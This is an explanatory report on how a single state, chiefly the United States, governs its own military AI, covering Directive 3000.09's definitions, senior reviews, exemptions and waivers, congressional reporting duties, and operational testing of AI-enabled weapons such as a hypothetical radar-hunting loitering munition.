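# How a single state governs its own military AI: testing, evaluation and human control over the use of force

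## What a state can decide for itself about military AI

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for tasks ranging from scheduling repairs and translating intercepted messages to finding targets and guiding weapons. A state governs it by deciding which systems its forces may buy, how to test them, who approves them and which decisions stay with people. Weapons that pick their own targets are the most disputed use. Diplomats have discussed international rules for these weapons for more than a decade. Meanwhile, each state that builds or buys them relies on its own orders, tests, lawyers and contracts.

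The law of war already applies to military AI. Parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) sets out. These duties fall on states and people, but they don't specify how much of the work leading up to an attack a machine may do.

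### The targeting sequence

Soldiers often call the steps of an attack the kill chain. Forces find a possible target, identify it, decide whether to attack it and with what, strike, and assess the result. Militaries divide this sequence differently, but the order hardly varies. US doctrine for fleeting targets, for example, has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

Suppose a drone's camera picks up a truck on a road. An analyst compares the video with older images and intercepted radio traffic, and concludes that the truck carries rockets. A commander, perhaps with a lawyer at hand, weighs the value of destroying it against the danger to nearby houses, then chooses a weapon and a moment. An aircraft drops a bomb. The drone passes over again, and the analyst checks what the bomb hit.

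A military can use AI at any of these points. Software can search far more video than analysts could watch, label the objects in it, and match them against other intelligence. It can rank the candidates, propose a weapon for each and estimate the damage. It can also steer a munition in its last seconds and compare images from before and after the strike. The consequences of a mistake depend a good deal on where it happens. If the software overlooks the truck, the force loses an opportunity. If it labels a bus as a rocket carrier, everyone at later steps works from that label, including the commander who weighs the target's value.

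### Weapons that select targets and software that recommends them

Under the US definition, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no further action from an operator. The weapon itself identifies targets, chooses which one to attack and strikes it. Anews points out that the person who activates it may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where. Autonomy in this sense has less to do with drones or AI than public debate suggests. A remotely piloted drone may leave every targeting decision to its pilot, while a ship's defensive gun that fires at anything approaching above a set speed can be autonomous without using AI.

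A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets, and a person decides whether to strike them. The same image-recognition program could also be used in an autonomous weapon, which can strike a target without that decision.

That line is hard to draw in practice. Government experts meeting in Geneva agreed on a working description of lethal autonomous weapons in September 2026, and their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had to explain what it covered. According to a United Nations transcript of the session, a system may fall outside the description if it attacks a specific group of targets that the attack's planners have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. If the planners name only a class of targets and the system selects which objects in that class to attack, it counts as autonomous. The same hardware could therefore count as autonomous when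 sent to attack any tank in a valley, but not when sent to attack six particular tanks that the planners had chosen.

Networks make it harder still to decide what counts as an autonomous weapon. The agreed wording covers any combination of weapons and technical components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari notes that earlier drafts required "functional integration", which would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery if the battery could fire without the station. Without that phrase, a sensor or an analysis program might count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it could send data to one. Sari was unsure whether the negotiators intended this.

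The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons covers only systems that are themselves weapons, according to the *Defense Primer* (2026) from the Congressional Research Service, the research staff of the US Congress. Software that only recommends targets can therefore fall outside the rules for autonomous weapons, even where it strongly influences who is attacked.

### In, on and out of the loop

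Three phrases describe a person's role in using a weapon. With a human in the loop, a person must start each engagement. With a human on the loop, the weapon can engage by itself, but a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets after activation, and nobody supervises each engagement. The Congressional Research Service matches these to the US categories of semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. A weapon with a human in the loop can still be highly automated. A fire-and-forget missile is in this category because a person chose its target, even though it flies there without further human control.

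The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe a person's place in the decision process but say little about what that person can do. An operator with ten seconds and a coloured box on a screen is in the loop, and so is a commander with a day, an intelligence file and a lawyer. Someone on the loop has a veto, but it is useful only if they notice that something has gone wrong in time to act before impact. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can reduce either role to a formality even when the official approval process stays the same.

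### Control and judgment

Many states and most campaigners therefore ask for more than a human in the loop. They want meaningful human control, though they have not agreed on a single definition. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) described such control as absent when the machine, rather than the operator, determines where, when or against what force is applied. Testing matters because a person who presses the button without being able to foresee what the weapon will do does not control it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) treated testing in realistic and varied conditions, and adequately predictable and reliable targeting functions, as essential to meaningful control.

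The United States uses a different standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, called "appropriate" a flexible term with no fixed level, because what is appropriate can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. Human judgment here means involvement in the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and it doesn't require manual control.

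Suppose a commander sends a munition to circle for two hours over twenty square kilometres and attack any air-defence radar it detects. Under the US standard, the commander's informed choice of the area, the period and the type of target could count as enough human judgment. Someone applying meaningful human control would also ask whether the commander can predict what will be in that area in two hours' time, and whether anyone can call the munition back. For a short flight over a small area of desert, the two standards probably lead to the same conclusion. Their conclusions diverge as the area grows and the flight gets longer.

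The case for flexibility is that a fixed threshold of human control would sometimes hinder a military for no benefit. For example, a ship under missile attack has only seconds to respond, too little time for a sailor to approve every shot at an incoming missile. *Human Responsibility Retained*, from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war institute at the US Military Academy, reports that American delegates have declined fixed thresholds that could constrain military operations. However, a flexible standard with no minimum is very hard to fail.

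Negotiators in Geneva tried to combine the two ideas in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter by disarmament campaigners, records Australia, Brazil, Germany, the United Kingdom and the ICRC among the supporters. Austria and Belgium preferred the word "meaningful", while Israel, Russia and the United States opposed the whole phrase. The text that the experts adopted in September 2026 affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version no longer mentioned predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, references the ICRC had asked the negotiators to keep. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye then said that it did not read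 the text as requiring constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

Human Rights Watch argued in January, in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), that the substance matters more than the exact term. That seems right, because either term means little until somebody specifies how large an area the weapon may operate in, for how long, against what targets, and who can stop it. At present only states do that, for their own forces.

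### The tools a state has without a treaty

The broadest tool is a policy directive, an order from the defence ministry to its own staff. It can define categories of weapon, assign responsibility and require approvals. The US directive, for instance, requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. A minister can usually issue or rewrite a directive without a vote in the legislature.

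Testing supplies facts that the other tools depend on, such as how often a system misidentifies objects, in what conditions it fails, and whether its operators notice when it does. Without them, lawyers and commanders have to guess.

Legal weapons reviews are the only measure here that a treaty requires. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state conducts the review itself, and the article doesn't prescribe a method or require the state to publish the result.

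The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so it has no treaty obligation under Article 36. It reviews weapons anyway, under Pentagon policy that dates from 1974, three years before the protocol. American reviewers ask whether a specific rule bans the weapon, whether it would cause superfluous injury, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate. The United Nations transcript shows that Türkiye, which is also not a party to the protocol, accepted the September text's passage on legal reviews on the understanding that each state would conduct them according to its own obligations.

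AI makes this kind of review harder. Unlike a rifle, a target-recognition program that has passed review can behave differently after an update, or over a city if its developers trained it on images of open country. A review also determines whether forces can use a weapon lawfully, but does not show that they will do so on a particular occasion. If Sari is right about the breadth of the Geneva wording, states may also have to review sensors and software that nobody has so far thought of as weapons.

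Operator training and rules of engagement govern how forces use a system in operations. Training should teach operators what the system does well and what it does badly. Rules of engagement are a commander's orders on when, where and against whom forces may use force, and they can restrict a weapon to much less than it is technically able to do. A commander might permit a weapon's automatic mode only at sea, or require a person to approve every shot from a system that could fire on its own. States usually keep these orders secret so that enemies cannot read them.

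Contracts matter more for AI than for older weapons, because a private company often holds the training data, the test records and the ability to change the software. A ministry that fails to buy access to these may be unable to test its own system properly. A supplier can also try to write limits on use into the contract. The last tool is the audit, in which inspectors, state auditors or a parliamentary committee compare what a ministry ordered with what its staff did. They sometimes publish their findings, and audits are the most likely of these tools to make public what the ministry would prefer to keep private.

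### Why national rules carry the weight

International rules may come, but not soon. The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call in a committee of the UN General Assembly to negotiate an instrument. At the review conference the next month, the United States proposed five years of discussion on nonbinding guidelines, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026), and the delegates reached a compromise early on 21 November.

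Under that compromise, a group of government experts has two years to develop an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, and will recommend what legal form it should take. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, stressed in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) that a binding protocol remains possible, but the result could also be a set of guidelines that any state may ignore. Even a binding protocol would apply only to the states that joined it, and each would still have to turn it into orders, tests and training for its own forces.

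At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate accepted that human control helps to secure compliance with the law, but wanted states to decide the specific forms and methods of control, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate warned the same meeting against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", which is roughly what exists now. This arrangement is awkward because the state that writes the rules can usually also waive them, and it judges its own compliance.

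Any case of a state governing its own military AI raises three questions. What does the rule require, stated precisely enough that someone could violate it? What did the developers, testers, commanders and operators do? How could anyone outside the armed forces know? The last question is often the hardest to answer because public information does not always show how far humans were involved in a particular attack. Outsiders mostly have to piece together what happened from accident inquiries, auditors' reports, court papers and journalists with inside sources. This evidence may not let them distinguish a state that follows a secret rule from one that ignores a published rule.

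## The US directive on autonomy in weapons

Directive 3000.09, a standing order to the armed services and the rest of the Pentagon, contains the American rules for weapons that pick their own targets. Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter signed the first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), on 21 November 2012. It was the first policy any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013). Campaigners were calling for a broad ban that week, and Gubrud, in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), read the order as a presumption that the United States would build such weapons.

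The Department of Defense amended the directive in May 2017, and in January 2023 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks replaced it with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). According to the official explanation in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), the department updated the directive because technology, the department's structure and the security environment had changed, but the core of the policy stayed the same. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the new version did not radically change the old one, and called it an inadequate response to concerns about autonomous weapons. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the 2023 directive.

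Many details did change, and some matter. The best guide to them is Scharre (2023), a line-by-line commentary in *NOTEWORTHY*. Paul Scharre led the Pentagon working group that drafted the 2012 directive and later joined the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

### Who selects the target

The definitions depend on who selects the target, not on how sophisticated the software is. The Department of Defense counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous because they can select and engage targets by themselves once activated. Their operators can end an engagement, including after a malfunction, before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The 2023 text defines an operator as a person, so one program can't serve as another program's operator.

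Semi-autonomous weapons may, by themselves, find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer themselves to the target in the final approach. The operator must still decide which targets to attack.

Much therefore depends on the phrase "specific target group", which the 2012 directive used without defining. Scharre reports that the phrase caused considerable confusion and regards its new definition as the most significant clarification in the 2023 version. A specific target group is now "a discrete group of potential targets", such as one particular flight of enemy aircraft or one particular flotilla. A "general class of targets or a specific type of target" does not qualify, and the directive gives a particular model of tank as an example of a type. The Geneva working description makes much the same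 distinction, so a missile sent to attack any frigate of one model would count as autonomous under both.

Pentagon lawyers could still disagree about borderline cases. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation which aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If its software can't tell those tanks from others of the same model, the swarm is in effect searching for a type of target. But the directive classifies a weapon by what its users intend, and they intended to hit one formation. The directive has no rule for a target group that scatters while the weapon is in flight.

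A second difficulty is that a weapon counts as autonomous if it is able to select targets, but as semi-autonomous if people intend to use it only against targets that people have selected, so one machine can fit both descriptions. Anduril, an American defence company, markets its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but Just Security notes that in a 2023 interview its chief executive described the operator as making the final decision on each target. That would make the Altius a possible autonomous weapon that its users operate as a semi-autonomous one. The 2023 directive partly addresses this problem by requiring a weapon with both kinds of mode to get the same approvals as any other autonomous weapon, even if its crew rarely uses the autonomous mode. It is less clear whether this also applies to an ability that exists in the software but that nobody intends to use.

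The 2012 directive had a safeguard for one such case. Designers of a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle had to make sure that the weapon would not start choosing new targets if it lost contact with its operator. The 2023 version dropped this requirement, but it still tells designers to minimise failures, including those caused by degraded communications and jamming, so it partly covers the same risk in more general terms. Lost contact is a common problem. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones attacked airfields deep inside Russia, and Just Security reports that they could continue towards targets after losing the radio link, though operators had selected the final target groups on their screens.

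### What the directive leaves out

The Department of Defense's directive does not cover unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand (with a laser or a wire, for example), mines, unexploded ordnance, cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, or autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems.

Some of these exclusions are easy to understand. Unguided artillery shells don't select targets. Although mines attack whatever sets them off without an operator, they have their own body of law. The exclusion of cyber capabilities is broad enough that it would cover a program that chose which enemy networks to disable.

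The 2023 directive added an exclusion for systems that aren't weapons, such as software that only recommends targets, and it probably matters most for AI. If an aircrew drops a bomb on coordinates that a program recommended, the strike may involve no autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Just Security raises the same problem about what Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan and carry out several steps of an operation. Such agents would be part of a larger network of sensors, software and weapons, but the directive's definitions apply to one weapon at a time.

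### Two approvals

Most autonomous weapons outside a few exempt categories need senior review, in which three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The first approval comes from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Under the 2012 directive, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had the vice chairman's role in the review, and a single under secretary covered both technology and acquisition, but the Pentagon split that office in 2018.

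The revised directive defines both formal development and fielding, which the original did not. In the largest programmes, formal development begins at Milestone B, a decision point in the Pentagon's buying process. In other programmes, it begins after the preliminary design review, once the main technologies are mature. Research before that point needs no senior approval. Fielding means putting a weapon into operational use or making it available for such use, which excludes tests and exercises. A prototype counts as fielded if troops take it on operations, whatever kind of contract paid for it.

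A service that wants approval sends its request to the under secretary for policy. Scharre says the old directive set out a review but did not make clear how to start one or whom to ask whether a weapon needed it. The 2023 version clarifies both points and creates an Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, with members from the policy, acquisition, research, legal, testing and AI offices and from the Joint Staff. The group advises the services and supports the three approvers but makes no decisions itself. Its members must all be federal employees or serving military personnel, so contractors cannot join.

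The approvers have seven things to verify each time. The first list is mostly about designs and plans, and the second asks for evidence.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of judgment in the planned use | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its controls, doctrine and training let them do so, with care and within the law |
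| Time and place | The weapon will finish an engagement within the time and area its users intend, or else stop or ask an operator | No separate item |
| Bystanders and other non-targets | The design and the planned use account for the risks to them | No separate item |
| Failure and interference | The design minimises the probability and consequences of failure | Safety, anti-tamper and cyber protections are in place, and staff monitor for changes that could cause failures |
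| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate, and the controls are easy to understand, show the system's status and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off |
| AI ethics | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's AI ethical principles | Use of the AI will be consistent with the principles |
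| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a review |

The 2012 directive required a weapon to complete its engagements within a timeframe that matched its users' intentions, and the 2023 version extended this requirement to geographic area and other relevant constraints. Scharre takes this to mean that the Pentagon can't field an autonomous weapon without limits in time and space. The 2023 version also added a check on risks to non-targets. This addition came surprisingly late, since the fear that a weapon will attack the wrong thing drives much of the opposition to autonomy.

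Other wording became softer. The 2012 directive required testing and training to "ensure" that a weapon worked as expected, while the 2023 version required them to "provide sufficient confidence" that it did. The Department of Defense also explained that, to minimise failures, designers must reduce the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. They need not reach the lowest possible risk, since that would mean a weapon that never fires. This is reasonable, but it leaves three officials to decide how many unintended engagements are acceptable. The directive makes the research chief responsible for developing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it doesn't set any itself.

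### The four exempt categories

Senior review comes on top of the Pentagon's ordinary approvals for weapons. Four categories need only the ordinary ones:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which anyone intends them to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed vehicles, ships, aircraft or installations with personnel against attacks that are urgent or come in large numbers, and that select only materiel targets;
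- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that select materiel targets in order to defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles or vessels;
- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel targets, which in the 2012 directive included some forms of electronic attack.

The 2023 directive limits the senior review to autonomous weapons, including those that also have a semi-autonomous mode. The Congressional Research Service describes the review as also covering some semi-autonomous weapons, which was the case under the 2012 directive.

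"Materiel" is the military's word for equipment, so the restriction means that an exempt defensive weapon may not select people themselves as targets. The protection is limited, because an aircraft with a crew aboard is still materiel, as Scharre's list of examples implies. An exempt air-defence system could therefore kill a pilot by mistake.

The 2023 directive widened the exemptions. Originally, a supervised defensive weapon was exempt only if it was at the place it defended, where someone could reach it and shut it down if it malfunctioned. The new version allows networked defence, in which the weapon and its operators are in different places. It also added an exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. Scharre points out that the Pentagon can now put a supervised weapon such as Aegis, the Navy's shipboard combat system, on an uncrewed vessel without special approval.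 He also notes that this exemption lacks the limits that apply to the defence of crewed ships and bases, with no reference to "local defense" or to urgent or mass attacks. On a generous reading, a supervised weapon might then operate quite far from the vehicles it was meant to defend.

The directive requires a record that a weapon is exempt from senior review, and why, once before development and again before fielding. The under secretary for acquisition must make this part of the buying process. Until 2023, no step in that process required a programme's managers to ask whether their weapon needed senior review.

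### Four weapons on the flow chart

A flow chart in the 2023 directive shows the order in which officials apply these rules. They first ask whether an earlier senior approval covers the weapon, or whether its users intend it only as a semi-autonomous weapon. If neither is true, they check the three other exemptions. A weapon that fits none of them goes to senior review, and if the reviewers reject it, the Pentagon may not develop or field it.

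A ship's gun with an automatic mode for firing at incoming missiles, for example, is an autonomous weapon because it selects its own targets in that mode, even if it also has a manual mode. It is exempt from senior review, however, because it defends a crewed ship against missiles that arrive within seconds and the crew can stop it. The services can therefore buy it through the ordinary process. If the designers removed the crew's ability to stop it, it would no longer be operator-supervised and would need senior review. If the Navy moved the gun to an uncrewed boat and kept the remote supervision, it would still be exempt today, though it would not have been in 2012.

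A homing missile fired at a formation of tanks is a simpler case. The operator chose the formation, and the missile selects only which of those tanks to hit and how to reach it. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon expressly includes "fire and forget" missiles and those that lock on to a target after launch, but only if crews use tactics and procedures that maximize the chance that the chosen targets will be the only ones in the seeker's view when it switches on. The classification therefore depends on how people use the missile as well as on how it works. A missile with a wide field of view could be semi-autonomous on paper but quite dangerous if fired at a formation driving past a column of buses.

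A loitering munition is a small drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it. Suppose a commander sends one to patrol an area for an hour and destroy any radar of one type. The commander has chosen a type of target, not a specific target group, so the munition is autonomous. It isn't defending a base or a vehicle, and it uses explosives, so it fits none of the exemptions and needs both senior approvals. A button that lets an operator call off the attack would make it operator-supervised but wouldn't exempt it, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defence. Israel's Harpy drone could already detect, attack and destroy radars in the early 1990s, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

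Suppose the three officials approve the munition, and two years later its maker retrains the software to find mobile missile launchers instead of radars, leaving the airframe and warhead unchanged. The Department of Defense requires a new review when a weapon's algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the reviewers approved. Because its targets have changed, the retrained munition should go back for approval before formal development and again before fielding. Retraining the software on more pictures of the same radar would probably not require a new review, but the new software would still need testing.

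Scharre calls the rule on modified weapons particularly consequential. It matters for AI because an update can change what a weapon attacks without changing how the weapon looks. But the directive gives no measure of "substantially". The rule also applies only if a change takes the weapon outside the scope of its earlier approval, so much depends on how broadly the first reviewers wrote that approval. If they approved attacks on "air-defence equipment" rather than on one type of radar, an update that adds launchers as targets might already be covered. Program managers who expect frequent updates therefore have a reason to ask for the broader wording.

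The rule also applies to combatant commanders, who run American operations in each region. They need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption. For example, a commander would need approval to take a drone that the Pentagon bought as semi-autonomous, switch off the step at which an operator chooses the target, and let it select and attack targets on its own.

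### The waiver

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive doesn't define that phrase or limit how long a waiver lasts. Scharre describes the provision as an escape clause from the approval process.

The 2012 directive already included the waiver, but the 2023 version made it easier to request. Originally, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and technology, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs all had to request it. The 2023 version replaced "and" with "or" in the list of officials, so the vice chairman or any one of three under secretaries can now request it, even if the others object. The deputy secretary still has to approve it.

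The other change concerns the legal item in the review, the only item that the Department of Defense did not allow to be waived in 2012. The 2023 text has no such exception, so on its face a waiver can remove the reviewers' duty to verify that lawyers have finished their work. The legal review itself probably remains mandatory, because another paragraph of the directive orders the services to conduct legal reviews of all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The waiver doesn't cover that paragraph or the paragraphs on testing, so it removes only the check by senior officials that the legal reviews and testing have been done.

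### Neither a ban nor a human in the loop

American policy does not prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons, as a Congressional Research Service primer states, although people often describe the directive as a ban. The directive instead sets conditions for approving them. It doesn't prohibit even weapons that select people as targets, but these don't qualify for the exemptions for defensive weapons, so they would have to go through senior review.

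The directive doesn't require a human in the loop either. Its central standard, which the 2023 revision left unchanged, is "appropriate levels of human judgment", and a commander can exercise that judgment before launch. The ship's gun has a human on the loop, but the radar-hunting munition could be eligible for approval even if nobody watched it after launch.

Pentagon officials sometimes describe more human control than the directive requires. In June 2026 an official quoted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* said that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The same official said that the department's AI did not autonomously select or strike targets. These may be fair descriptions of the Pentagon's practice at the time, but the department could change that practice without changing the directive.

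The directive specifies who must authorise a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but only records of the reviews could show whether they have authorised one. Just Security therefore goes further than the text supports when it suggests that, on a natural reading of the directive, the United States does not currently authorise the use of any such weapon.

### How elastic is "appropriate"?

Critics object that nobody has defined "appropriate levels of human judgment", a point Liang (2026) makes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Just Security reports that the US mission to the United Nations in 2016 described the standard as deliberately vague. Without a stated minimum, an official could call very little supervision appropriate.

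In its defence, the Pentagon says the right human role depends on the weapon, as the government argued in its 2018 paper. The four examples lend this some support. Human judgment matters most for the ship's gun when the crew decides whether to turn on the automatic mode, and for the radar-hunting munition during planning, when someone should check what else in the area gives off a similar signal.

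This is a good argument against one fixed level of control for every weapon, but it doesn't rule out a directive that is more specific about each kind. The 2023 version is already more specific than its critics sometimes allow, and it sets requirements that a weapon could fail. Operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and know how to switch its functions off. They must also be trained in what the weapon cannot do. A weapon that can't finish an engagement within its limits must stop or request more input. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, relied on these requirements in a June 2026 letter asking the defense secretary how the Pentagon would preserve safeguards in the next revision. Gallego (2026) listed geographic limits, the ability to terminate an engagement and resistance to enemy manipulation among the things the review process was meant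 to secure.

Several of the firmer requirements depend on what the weapon's users intend. A weapon must keep to a time and an area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If a commander intends a munition to search for targets for two days across half a province, a weapon that does so meets the requirement. The directive therefore does much more to keep a weapon within the commander's plan than to protect civilians from a bad plan. It leaves that protection to the law of war, the rules of engagement and the three reviewers' judgment of what is appropriate.

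The directive could specify more. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds requirements to it. According to Liang, the draft would require autonomous weapons to allow supervision and intervention, include fail-safe mechanisms for taking manual control, and keep records of the data and logic they used to select targets. An inspector could check for each of these. None of them sets a single level of control for every weapon, so the Pentagon's argument for flexibility is a weak objection to them.

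### What the public can find out

The directive is public, which is more than most states offer, but its application is mostly secret. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the department had said little about how it applies the directive or which weapons the review has covered. The Congressional Research Service wrote in March 2026 that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had or was developing lethal autonomous weapons. There is no public count of reviews, approvals, refusals or waivers, so outsiders can't tell how many weapons the three officials have reviewed or whether they have ever rejected one.

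Congress has used three successive defence policy acts to obtain more information about the directive and its use. The act for fiscal year 2024 requires the secretary of defense to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain why it was made. The act for fiscal year 2025 requires an annual report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. According to DefenseScoop (2024), the first report was due by 31 December 2025. Each report must list the weapons that senior officials have approved under the directive and those that have received waivers, with dates for both, as well as those still under review.

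The act for 2026 requires faster notice of waivers. According to PolicyRisk's *Notification Requirements for Waivers Issued Under Department of Defense Guidance* (2026), the secretary must tell the defence committees about any waiver within 30 days, and state the reason for it, the system or technology concerned and how long it will last. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws, notes that the same section added legal reviews to the provisions on the annual report.

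These duties require disclosure to a few committees of Congress, not to the public. The law on waivers requires an unclassified notice but permits a classified annex, and AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* describes a similar arrangement for the annual reports. The Pentagon could put the names of the weapons in the annex. Notice of a waiver can also arrive up to 30 days after the deputy secretary grants it, when troops may already be using the weapon.

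The annual report to the committees lists only weapons that went through the senior review, are going through it or received a waiver. A weapon that officials judged exempt would not appear, even though that judgment may be the most important decision anyone made about it. The written record of that decision stays inside the Pentagon.

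## Testing AI-enabled weapons in the United States

The officials who conduct the senior review of an autonomous weapon depend on other people's test results. In developmental testing, engineers from the manufacturer and the programme office test parts and prototypes to find faults while changes are still cheap. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the weapon in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. Each service has an agency that runs these operational tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created in 1983, sits above the agencies. The director approves the operational test plans of the largest programmes and of others on an oversight list, judges the results, and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress.

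Two documents contain most of the rules for AI. Section 3 of the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy applies to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, however the Pentagon buys it and whether or not the testing office oversees it. The more detailed rules are in the department's manual *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), which took effect on 9 December. The manual covers AI-enabled systems in general, including software that recommends targets, which the directive leaves out. But it excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (software that learns by trial and error) until test procedures for them mature. Neither document therefore covers a language model that drafts target lists, although the Pentagon's general rules on operational testing may still apply.

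The manual may soon change. In March 2026, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* announced that the testing office and its partners would overhaul test policy, guidance and manuals. DAU, the Pentagon's university for acquisition staff, still listed the manual's parent instruction in its *Policies and Guides Change Log* in 2026.

### One munition from data to the field

Suppose the loitering munition described earlier, which hunts one type of air-defence radar, recognises radars with a camera and a program that learned from labelled pictures. Nobody wrote down rules for what a radar looks like, so the testers have to start by examining the pictures.

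The Pentagon's manual divides the data into four sets. Developers train the program on the first and use the second to adjust its settings. Developers and testers both use the third to measure the finished program. Only the testers can see the fourth, the independent test set, since developers who can see the test data tend to tune the program to it, perhaps without meaning to. This set must not contain any picture from the other three, and it must include unfamiliar conditions and allow for faulty inputs. For this munition, it might show radars in snow, under camouflage nets or parked beside lorries of a similar shape.

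Testers must then choose what to measure, and a single score can mislead. Suppose the program examines 1,000 objects, of which 50 are radars. It finds 45 of the radars and mislabels 15 other objects as radars. It has classified 980 objects correctly, so its accuracy is 98%, but that figure is high mainly because most objects in a landscape aren't radars. Its recall, the share of real radars that it found, is 90%. Its precision, the share of its "radars" that are real, is only 75%. If the munition attacked everything it labelled as a radar, a quarter of its attacks would hit something else. The manual calls for all three figures.

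Next, engineers install the program in the drone. They may have to compress it to run on a small processor, which can change its answers, so the manual requires testers to consider the effects of compression. Testers must also evaluate the program together with the sensors, the other software and the operator. A good score on pictures may not predict how well the whole weapon will perform. The think tank CNAS (2025) makes the general point that technical measures of a component may not correlate directly with operational performance.

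The team can run thousands of simulated flights before the munition first flies, sometimes with the real flight computer connected to an artificial camera feed. They can simulate events that would be too dangerous or expensive to stage live, such as a loss of navigation over a crowded road. Developmental flights follow on a test range, with dummy radars and no warhead. The engineers check whether the munition stops when ordered and stays within its limits on time and area.

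In the operational test, soldiers with normal training replace the engineers, and a team playing the enemy tries to defeat the weapon. The team may switch off or move radars, jam the radio link or put out decoys. The directive requires confidence that weapons work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", so an enemy team that follows a fixed script isn't enough. The directive's definition of failure covers human error, confusing displays, spoofing and unanticipated battlefield situations, as well as coding errors. If the munition hits a lorry because an operator misread the screen, the testers should record a failure of the weapon system. The manual adds questions about users, including whether they can predict what the system will do and notice unexpected behaviour soon enough to prevent harm.

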